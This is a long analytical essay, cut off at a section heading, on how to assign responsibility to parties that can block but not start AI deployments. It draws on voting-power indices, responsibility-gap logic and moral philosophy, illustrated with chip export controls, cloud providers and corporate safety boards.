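# The Responsibility of Those Who Can Block an AI Deployment but Cannot Start One

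## Who can block an AI deployment, and what it means to be responsible

In AI governance, a veto holder is an actor who can stop a training run, cloud access or a release but cannot bring one about alone. Examples include a company that rents out computers and a government office that licenses chip exports. The initiator is the actor who proposes and carries out the training run or release, usually the model's developer. When a released model injures someone, the initiator is the obvious party to question, but there may also be veto holders who could have stopped the release but did not. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether such people share the responsibility, in cases involving bystanders, suppliers and inspectors. The question now matters in practice for AI because developers depend on a small number of suppliers and officials, some of whom have begun to use their vetoes.

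### Three powers

An initiator decides what to train and when to release it. A veto holder can block training or release until it agrees, withdraw support from a model that people already use, or do both.

In June 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June. It covered both models and applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, as ITPro explained in *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off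 for everyone. The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June. The government had neither built nor sold either model, yet it ended the use of both in a day. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should have this power. It objected that the action lacked a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", as Gulf News quoted in *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

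The White House also tried to restrict a model before its release by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI objected that this should not become the long-term default. Such a request has no formal force, but a developer that has just seen a competitor go offline will probably not treat it as optional. Anyone judging the White House's responsibility for what such a model later does would have to decide whether to count its practical power or only its legal power.

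The two blocking powers also differ in how long they last. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Nobody can practically contain the copies after that, as Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, so refusing beforehand is almost the only way to block such a model. A model that runs on a company's own servers can still be blocked for as long as people use it.

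### The main veto holders

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, with actors at every stage who could prevent some harm. The table below includes only those with a recognisable veto and adds the developer's board committee, roughly in the order in which a model reaches them.

| Veto holder | What it can refuse beforehand | What it can withdraw afterwards |
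|---|---|---|
| Export authority | A licence to ship advanced chips | Foreign users' access to a hosted model, as in June 2026 |
| Chip supplier | The sale of the chips | Further deliveries |
| Compute provider | Machines for training or hosting | Access to those machines |
| Board committee | The company's own launch | The company's continued sale of the model |
| Certifier or regulator | An approval that the law requires | The same approval, once given |
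| Distributor or app store | A place in its catalogue | That place, which cuts off new customers there |

At the chip stage, the US Commerce Department and the seller can each stop the same shipment. Companies asked the department for permission to send 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and it approved about 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, then stopped shipping its H200 to China even though it held some licences. Under a rule of November 2026, an exporter also needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly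 the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Soon afterwards, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million chip lease, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

Compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power used to train or run AI models, can act faster than anyone at the chip stage. Chip restrictions take time to disrupt a business, whereas a provider can revoke cloud access in real time, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. Providers can already close a customer's account without a new law, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators require them to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules. To enforce the rules, a provider could refuse to host an unlicensed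 model or shut down a running model that had begun to spread like a computer worm.

A board committee has a veto only if the company's rules let it hold back a launch that management wants. A committee that can only advise has no veto, and neither do some public bodies that look like regulators. The clearest example is CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models. By May 2026 all five major American developers were giving it access to models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But participation was voluntary, and nobody in the government or at the developers is legally required to listen to the centre, as Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The veto belonged to its parent, the Commerce Department, which formally made the June shutdown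 decision. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier and to have had little influence on the decision, although its staff were best placed to judge the model. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Distributors, the last group, usually have the weakest veto. Customers can get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of those three dropped it, the other two would continue to sell it. An app store that controls most of the software on a phone has a stronger veto, but only over the app. Users may still be able to reach the model through a website.

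### Few veto holders are only that

Most of the companies in the table have several roles. Amazon is both a compute provider and a distributor of Fable 5, and its researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards that set off the June shutdown. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. As a distributor, Amazon could at most have removed the model from its own catalogue, but telling the government led to a veto that affected every customer, including those of its competitors.

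Financial ties between firms complicate the picture further. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to trace ties among the firms that supply the chips, computing power, data, models, software and services in AI products. Microsoft and OpenAI had a recorded investment tie in all 48 months and a supply tie in 39. Google and Anthropic had a recorded link in 44 months, through a mix of investment, supply and partnership. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, invested 1.3 billion euros in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and took an advisory seat on its strategic committee. The records cover only what companies and journalists published, so private deals are missing, and the real ties are probably closer than the recorded ones.

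A cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money as both a supplier and an owner when it refuses that developer service. It may also know more than an ordinary supplier, and it stands to gain from the release it is supposed to be checking. It still has a veto, but anyone judging its responsibility has to consider its roles one at a time. Google rents out computing power, supplies data, trains models and sells applications, so it is an initiator when it releases its own model and a veto holder when Anthropic releases one on Google's machines. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly recommend that lawmakers regulate the part a company plays in the chain that leads to a harm, whatever else the company does.

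### Four senses of "responsible"

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the ambiguity of the word plain in 1968 with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, which means that he had a duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He himself maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and storms can be causes too. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI, and their version separates four senses:

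- Being a cause. The actor has to be a cause of the outcome, and need not be the only one or the most important.
- Being blameworthy. The actor was a cause, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people may expect of one another.
- Being legally liable. A court can punish the actor or make it pay. In a claim for negligence the injured person must show that the actor owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered.
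- Having a duty to watch over something. This comes with a post or a role, and it exists before anything has gone wrong.

A person can be causally responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign. Her failure to stop causes a crash, but she is not to blame because she has no control over her body at that moment.

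Liability can also arise without causation. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is true of negligence but not of all liability in law. They themselves mention vicarious liability, in which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on their framework, says outright that an actor can be responsible in this way without having contributed to the cause.

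A veto holder's responsibility is nearly always for an omission. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions, including regulators and certification bodies, can be responsible for their omissions. They also warn against putting all the blame on whoever had the last chance to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but no one else was held criminally liable, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures. The last person who could have prevented a harm is easy to identify and blame, but she may be less at fault than the people who designed the system and put her in that position.

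The same paper proposes a test for duties, which is that each should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the actor's means, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. A safety committee's duty fails the last condition from the start if the committee must also meet the launch date.

### An invented case

The facts in real disputes are contested, so a simple case is useful for calculation. A developer proposes to release an AI system, and a compute provider and a regulator must both consent. Releasing the system produces $10 million in benefit if it is safe and $90 million in harm if it is not. If either the compute provider or the regulator refuses, the system is not released, and neither the benefit nor the harm occurs.

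The developer cannot release the system alone either, but it is still the initiator because it makes the proposal and will carry out the release. The other two parties can only approve or reject the proposal.

They can go wrong in two ways. A missed block means not vetoing a deployment that turns out to be harmful, which in this case costs 90 million dollars. A wrongful block means vetoing a deployment that would have been safe and useful, which forfeits a gain of 10 million dollars. The case does not specify how likely the harm is or what each of the three knows about it.

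### The order of questions

Porter and colleagues begin their own method with causes and move on to roles, liability and blame, though they allow that one could equally begin with roles. With a veto holder it makes sense to start from power, since an actor that could not have changed the outcome is hard to blame for it. An early "no" does not always end the matter, because the law may still make the actor pay. A judge should ask:

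1. Could the actor have stopped the harm, or would the release have gone ahead without it?
2. Did it do the harm, enable it by supplying the means or removing an obstacle, or merely allow it?
3. What did it know, or could it have found out, when it had to decide?
4. What would blocking have cost, counting the benefits lost if the system was safe after all?
5. What does the law demand of an actor in that position?
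6. What share of the responsibility falls to it, once the initiator and the other veto holders have theirs?

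## Could the actor have stopped it?

An actor with a veto can be held responsible for failing to block a deployment only if its veto would have stopped it. A company's rules may give a committee final approval over a launch, but the people running the launch may go ahead without asking it. A supplier may turn a developer away, and a competitor may fill the order instead. So anyone judging the actor's responsibility has to ask what would have happened if it had refused, as well as whether it had the right to refuse.

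### The safety board and the test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a submission to the British government ahead of its AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff prepared files for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. GPT-4 was among the models that went through the process.

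An early version of GPT-4 reached users before any such review, when Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the *New York Times* he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first (Roose, 2024). He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

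Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. He said the company first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The denial made the accusation look weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it. Microsoft then reversed itself. Shaw said Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, with some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, although approval came later.

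More came out in April 2026, when the *New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the part about India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". But it was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

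On Kokotajlo's account, the safety board blocked neither the test nor the wider release. If nobody told the board about the test, it could not have prevented the start. The *New Yorker*'s version makes this less certain, because someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan to advise against it. By the time of the wider release the board did know, and it could at least have objected. It is impossible to say whether Microsoft would have obeyed, since the board did not try to stop it. Microsoft made up half of the board and was also the company launching the product. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, so OpenAI's representatives probably could not have shut the product down themselves.

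Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to bypass a safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. The jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether her account was true.

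Microsoft did enforce the requirement on its own staff. In 2024 its researchers in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2 without the safety board's approval, and the company took it down, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. But Microsoft acted only after publication, so it could not remove any copies that people had already downloaded.

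Someone judging a veto of this kind should therefore find out who controlled the servers and the model weights, and whether the initiator needed anything from the veto holder to proceed. A compute provider is better placed to stop a deployment than a joint committee, because the developer needs the provider's machines but could go ahead without asking the committee.

### Measuring the power to block

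In 1971, the American sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure blocking power in voting. Economists have since applied his measures to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, as in Leech's *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (2002). According to *Voting Power* (2012), Coleman was perhaps the first researcher in the field to appreciate that the power to get something done differs from the power to stop it.

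The calculation starts by listing every possible group of actors who might say yes. Such a group is a coalition. A coalition is winning if its members are enough to carry the decision, and losing if they are not. An actor has a swing wherever its departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Coleman's two indices, as *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) defines them, are:

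- Power to prevent = the actor's swings ÷ the number of winning coalitions
- Power to initiate = the actor's swings ÷ the number of losing coalitions

In the invented case, a developer needs the consent of one compute provider and one regulator. The three actors can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Only the coalition of all three wins, and the other seven lose. Each actor has exactly one swing, because the full coalition fails if anyone leaves it. Dividing that swing by the one winning coalition gives each actor a power to prevent of 1, and dividing it by the seven losing coalitions gives a power to initiate of 1/7. Under an ordinary majority rule, the two indices would be equal. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out that they differ only when a decision needs a supermajority, a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. A release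 that needs everyone's consent is an extreme example.

Now suppose that three interchangeable cloud companies could host the system and that the developer needs only one of them. There are five actors and 32 coalitions. A winning coalition must contain the developer, the regulator and at least one cloud, which leaves seven possibilities. The developer is essential to all seven, so its power to prevent is still 1, and the same goes for the regulator. A given cloud is essential only in the one coalition where it is the sole cloud, so its power to prevent falls to 1/7. The same counting works for other numbers of clouds:

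| Interchangeable clouds | Winning coalitions | Each cloud's power to prevent | Developer's power to prevent | Developer's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/7 | 1 | 7/25 |
| 4 | 15 | 1/15 | 1 | 15/49 |

Competition among cloud providers weakens each provider's veto and makes it easier for the developer to get the consent it needs. If the three providers always acted together, they would count as one actor, and their joint power to prevent deployment would return to 1. A government can have the same effect by forbidding all three to host the system.

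The Indian test shows how much the result depends on identifying the correct rules before counting winning coalitions. If Microsoft could launch without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, then the board was never essential to a winning coalition, and its real power to prevent was 0, although someone working from the written procedure would have put it at 1.

A more serious limitation is that the indices do not reflect who proposes a release. The developer, the compute provider and the regulator all receive the same two scores in the original case, although only the developer can propose a release and carry it out. Coleman's "power to initiate" is a misleading name for this purpose because it measures how often an actor's consent would complete a coalition. A regulator that has never built anything can therefore score as high as the company that trained the model. An analyst has to identify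 the initiator from the facts of the case.

The indices also treat every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of real decisions. *Voting in the European Union* makes this point about countries, some of which vote together more often than others. Cloud companies' decisions can also be linked. If one company refuses a model because of a frightening test result, its competitors may have read the same result and may refuse too, in which case its refusal matters more than 1/7 suggests. Alternatively, a competitor may own shares in the developer and host the model regardless.

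An actor's great power to block is not evidence of safety. OpenAI's charter once committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely. According to notes, reported by Tech Brew, from Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, Microsoft's 2019 investment deal gave Microsoft a veto over any merger with such a rival, which could have let it block a safety measure.

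### How replaceable real suppliers are

Real suppliers are imperfect substitutes for one another. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues is the best available evidence of how much the industry depends on a few of them. For each part of the network, they calculated the share of recorded ties held by the best-connected tenth of companies. They also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared share. One divided by this index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

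| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

Computing power and hardware are the most concentrated part. But the figures count documented relationships, so a company with many small partnerships can outrank one with a single large contract. Cen and colleagues think revenue figures would probably show more concentration. Putting 18 interchangeable suppliers into Coleman's formula would be a mistake, because each would get a power to prevent of 1 in 262,143. That is implausibly low given how hard it is to rent enough chips for a large training run.

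Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of closely connected actors and counted each actor's ties to other clusters. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 such ties. AMD came second with 48, Microsoft and Google had 46 each, and Amazon had 33. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had only 27. Yet TSMC ranked furthest upstream among suppliers in a separate measure, and few firms would be harder to replace. Several cloud companies can host a finished model, but hardly anyone can make the most advanced chips, so "someone else would have supplied it" is a much better excuse for a host than for a chip maker.

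Replaceability also changes over time. OpenAI once relied heavily on Microsoft's machines, but by 2026 it was also offering its models through Google's cloud. A refusal by Microsoft would have hurt OpenAI far more in 2022 than in 2026, so a judge should use the market as it was on the day of the decision. The general trend is less clear. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, the top tenth's share of ties rose, which suggests growing concentration, but the equivalent number of equal-sized companies also rose, which suggests the opposite.

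### The two-key model

Coleman's indices describe power before anyone has decided anything. To judge an actor afterwards, one needs to know what it could have done on the path that events actually took. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give an exact method for this and illustrate it with the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles:

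1. The President decides whether to authorise a launch. If the President refuses, the process ends and the missiles stay in their silos.
2. If the President authorises it, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.
3. If both officers turn their keys, the missiles launch. If either holds back, they do not.

An actor is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the actor had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. We can check this by working backwards from the end and marking the points from which each actor could have forced or prevented a launch.

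Suppose the missiles launch. The President could have prevented this by refusing to authorise the launch, and either officer could have by not turning their key, so all three are counterfactually responsible for it.

Suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the President refuses to retaliate. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused. The officers could not have guaranteed one either, so nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure to launch, and there is a responsibility gap. The same gap arises if the President gives the order and one officer holds back. When that officer decided, the other might have held back too, so turning the key would not have guaranteed a launch.

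The invented AI case has the same structure if the three parties decide at the same time. If the developer, the compute provider and the regulator all consent to deploying a harmful system, each is counterfactually responsible for the $90 million of harm, but if one of them blocks a safe system, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the $10 million of lost benefit. A veto holder that cared only about counterfactual responsibility would therefore block every system.

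If there are three interchangeable cloud providers, the developer and the regulator are still responsible for the harmful release. No single provider is responsible, because none could have guaranteed that the other two would also refuse.

### Gaps and elected dictators

Naumov and Tao went on to prove which decision procedures have no gaps. They call an actor a dictator at a given point if it can guarantee either outcome from there, yes or no. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible path through it includes a point at which somebody is a dictator. It need not be the same person on every path. Their theorem states that a procedure is free of gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided that everyone can see the earlier moves. (Actors who do not know how to prevent a harm need separate treatment.)

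Half of the theorem is easy to see. Whatever the outcome, a dictator on the path could have guaranteed the other one and is therefore responsible. The converse, that only a dictator on the path can close every gap, takes a longer proof.

Two of their examples are close to corporate life. In one, the Vice President breaks ties in a Senate of two members. If the senators disagree, the Vice President is a dictator and is responsible for the result. If they agree, nobody could have changed the outcome alone, so there is a responsibility gap. In the other, a university dean can decide a matter personally or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever counterfactually responsible, since none can guarantee a majority. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because the dean could have settled the matter either way.

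This application to AI releases follows from Naumov and Tao's definitions, though they do not make it themselves. A chief executive who has full authority over a launch and hands the decision to a safety committee is in the dean's position, and stays responsible for what the committee decides. This changes once a release also needs an outside regulator's approval. The chief executive can still prevent a release but can no longer guarantee one, and so is not a dictator.

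The order of decisions matters too. Suppose the developer has committed to the release, the compute provider decides next, and the regulator decides last. If the provider consents, the regulator can guarantee either outcome, which makes it a dictator. It is then counterfactually responsible both for blocking wrongly and for failing to block when it should have. If the provider refuses, the regulator never gets to decide. No one is then responsible for the lost benefit, because the provider could not have guaranteed a release that the regulator might still have blocked. Any system in which two independent parties must consent has some outcome for which no one is responsible.

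Such systems are not necessarily badly designed. Closing the gap would mean giving somebody, on every path, the power to force a release alone. The people who designed the missile procedure clearly preferred a gap to that, and many people would make the same choice for a dangerous AI system. But the gap leaves the users who would have benefited from a safe system with nobody to hold to account.

### When two parties must agree to prevent the harm

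In the missile procedure, the gap is in responsibility for inaction. A different procedure can leave a gap in responsibility for the harm itself. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, the execution goes ahead unless both a clemency board and the governor support a petition. Suppose that both decline, and DNA evidence later proves that the prisoner was innocent. Either refusal was enough to ensure the execution, so neither party could have prevented it alone, and neither is counterfactually responsible for it.

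Even when the board decides before the governor, someone could have guaranteed the prisoner's life only if the board supports clemency and the governor then refuses. If the board declines, it can say the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say the board had already ruled clemency out.

Under this test, if either the compute provider or the regulator can stop a release alone, both are responsible for a harmful release. But if shutting down a running model requires both to agree, and both do nothing while it causes harm, neither is responsible, because neither could have stopped it alone. The harm and the two failures to act may be the same in both cases. This matters for the design of emergency shutdowns, because requiring two bodies to agree gives each a ready excuse for not acting.

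The opposite problem is diffusion of responsibility. In an example Jiang and Naumov take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do it. Each factory could have saved the fish, so each is responsible and can blame the other. The same is true of a harmful AI release that needed consent from several parties, since any of them could have stopped it by refusing. This doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility among them. With three or four parties, the gaps and overlaps in responsibility can be found by hand. Jiang and Naumov proved that finding them in large procedures is computationally very hard, even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order.

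Many readers will feel that the clemency board and the governor must be responsible for something, and logicians have a concept for it. An actor "sees to it that" something happens if its own action guarantees it. The board's refusal guaranteed the execution, and so did the governor's, so each saw to it that the prisoner died. Similarly, a President who refuses to launch sees to it that there is no launch. A real case that Naumov and Tao described in earlier work shows the difference between guaranteeing an outcome and being able to prevent it. In 2018 a four-year-old boy in California found a gun and accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested her grandfather, whose previous conviction barred him from owning a gun. By keeping one, he guaranteed that he was breaking that law. He did nothing that guaranteed the girl's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun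 away.

In the invented case, with simultaneous decisions, the two tests give opposite answers:

| What happened | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? | Whose own decision guaranteed it? |
|---|---|---|
| All three consented and the system did harm | All three | Nobody |
| The regulator alone blocked a safe system | Nobody | The regulator |
| The regulator and the provider both blocked a safe system | Nobody | Both |

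A judge needs both tests, counterfactual responsibility and "seeing to it". The first suits cases where an actor should have blocked a deployment but didn't. The second suits wrongful blocks, because it holds an actor responsible for its own refusal. For example, a regulator that blocks a useful medical system cannot excuse itself by saying that the provider might have blocked it too.

### Frankfurt's objection

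Both 2025 papers take their idea of responsibility from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In his 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, he formulated the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov call this Frankfurt's definition, but he stated the principle in order to reject it.

In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but would rather not reveal his intentions. He will therefore step in only if Jones is about to decide against the action. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses someone only if he acted as he did *because* he had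 no alternative.

In an AI version, a cloud company gladly hosts a dangerous model for the money, unaware that the government was ready to order it to do so if it refused. The company could not have kept the model off its machines, but it can hardly excuse its choice by citing an order it never received.

Frankfurt's case does less damage to the formal test than it first appears to, because it is about an action, and a veto holder is usually criticized for an omission. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss a man on a beach who sees a child drowning, believes that he could save her, and decides not to bother. He does not know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. Most people judge that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, since he could not have saved her, though he is responsible for not trying. Similarly, a regulator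 whose objection everyone would have ignored may deserve criticism for keeping quiet, but it could not have prevented the harm. Philosophers still disagree about whether actions and omissions differ in this way, and it is not clear which of the two a company is doing when it keeps its servers running for a customer.

The test can also pick out people who did nothing wrong. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light, as the law expects, and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. In their model he alone is counterfactually responsible for the crash, because only he could have guaranteed that it did not happen, yet he is hardly to blame for it. Counterfactual responsibility is best treated as a finding about whether someone had the power to prevent an outcome. It leaves open what they knew, what duty they had, and how great a burden prevention would have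 been.

### "Someone else would have hosted it"

A veto holder's most likely excuse is replaceability. For example, a cloud company may admit that it hosted a harmful system but say that a competitor would have done so if it had refused. The philosopher William MacAskill argued similarly in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that someone who takes a job in a harmful industry may add little harm, since another person would have done the work anyway, and may do much good by giving the salary away. If only consequences matter and a competitor was certain to host the system, the cloud company's decision made no difference to the victims.

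A company that refuses is seldom certain to be replaced. Suppose that the release would cause 90 million dollars of harm, and that a developer refused by one cloud provider would find another nine times in ten. Refusal then averts an expected 9 million dollars of harm, which is a tenth of what a sole supplier could avert but still a large amount. Even if the developer finds another provider, the switch may take months or bring stricter conditions, and the first refusal may make other providers look more closely. But if the only alternative host would monitor the system less carefully, refusal could make the harm more likely, and the company then has a better argument for hosting the system than mere replaceability.

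The excuse is also somewhat circular. Cloud A says that B or C would have hosted the system, but B and C could each say the same about the other two. Each excuse is true because the other clouds were willing to host. Before their work on gaps, Naumov and Tao counted a group as blameworthy for an outcome if its members had a joint strategy to prevent it (*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, 2018). The three clouds could have prevented the deployment by all refusing, so by this definition they are blameworthy as a group, although no single cloud is.

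This definition counts too many groups as blameworthy. Under Naumov and Tao's axioms, if a group is blameworthy, so is any larger group that contains it, even if the added members are bystanders. The British philosopher Derek Parfit faced the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have avoided the harm by all acting differently. Among the suppliers in the invented case, that group is the three cloud providers.

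The cloud company's position is worse than that of Parfit's shooters in one respect. Both shooters fired, whereas if only cloud A hosted the system, B and C did nothing except stand ready. It would be odd to treat all three alike. Under a test used by legal theorists, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. Cloud A's machines belonged to such a set, together with the developer's release and the regulator's approval, but B's did not because nobody used them. A was therefore a cause of the harm even if B would have taken its place an hour later. The test also correctly counts both shooters as causes, since each bullet was enough by itself.

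So replaceability can reduce the difference that an actor made without removing its part in what happened. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. On a simple count of consequences, George should accept. Williams objected that this calculation leaves out a person's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what others do, though he did not deny that consequences matter. Someone who finds this persuasive will give the cloud company's excuse little weight, while a strict consequentialist will give it a lot but will want good evidence that another company would have taken its place.

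Frankfurt's point about reasons applies here too. If a company asked whether other suppliers would also refuse, and hosted the system because refusing was pointless, its explanation deserves consideration. Far more often, the company will have hosted the system for the revenue and thought of its competitors only after a complaint.

The same excuse can be made about the product instead of the host, by claiming that another developer would soon have released an equally dangerous system. Coleman's index cannot settle this, because a regulator with a power to prevent of 1 can stop this release, but the same harm may still come from a competitor's model that the regulator does not control. The excuse is strong if a comparable model is already available for download, and weak if a rival only plans to release one next year. In either form, the actor making the excuse should be able to name the replacement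 and show that it was able and willing to step in at the time.

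## Did the actor do, enable or allow the harm?

In the invented case, the developer, the compute provider and the regulator could each have stopped the harmful release, so all three are counterfactually responsible for its $90 million of harm. But the developer built and released the system, while the provider rented out machines and the regulator signed a form. Many moral philosophers think such differences matter because doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, a principle they call the doctrine of doing and allowing. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, illustrates it with a drowning child. A passer-by may let the child drown if attempting a rescue would kill him, but he may not push a child into a pond to save himself.

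According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not depend on whether a person intended the harm, how easily she could have avoided it, or whether she made it certain. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed him even if the doses had a 20% chance of failing. So knowing whose decision guaranteed an outcome does not settle who did the harm.

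### Starting a harmful sequence and letting one run

The most influential account comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*. When someone dies, we can usually identify the sequence of events that killed him and then ask who started it. Foot compared two rescues in which a party in a jeep is racing to save five people from the tide. In Rescue I, the party hears of another man in a different danger and leaves him to die, because the five would die if it stopped. In Rescue II, the man is trapped on the narrow road, and the jeep can reach the five only by driving over him. Each rescue saves five people and leaves one dead, yet most people would leave the man in Rescue I but refuse to drive over the man in Rescue II.

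Foot's explanation was that people have a right not to be interfered with and, sometimes, a right to be helped. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. For example, saving five lives justifies leaving one man unrescued, but not running him over.

Across several papers, Foot distinguished four ways in which a person can be related to a harmful sequence:

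- Initiating: setting the sequence going.
- Sustaining: keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- Enabling: removing a barrier that would have stopped it.
- Forbearing to prevent: not taking a step that would have stopped it.

Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as merely allowing it. The distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone physically moved, since an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by doing nothing. She also remarked that the moral problems about respirators would stay the same if the machines had to be switched on every morning. Supply contracts vary in the same way, since some lapse unless the supplier renews them and others run until it cancels.

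### The case against the distinction

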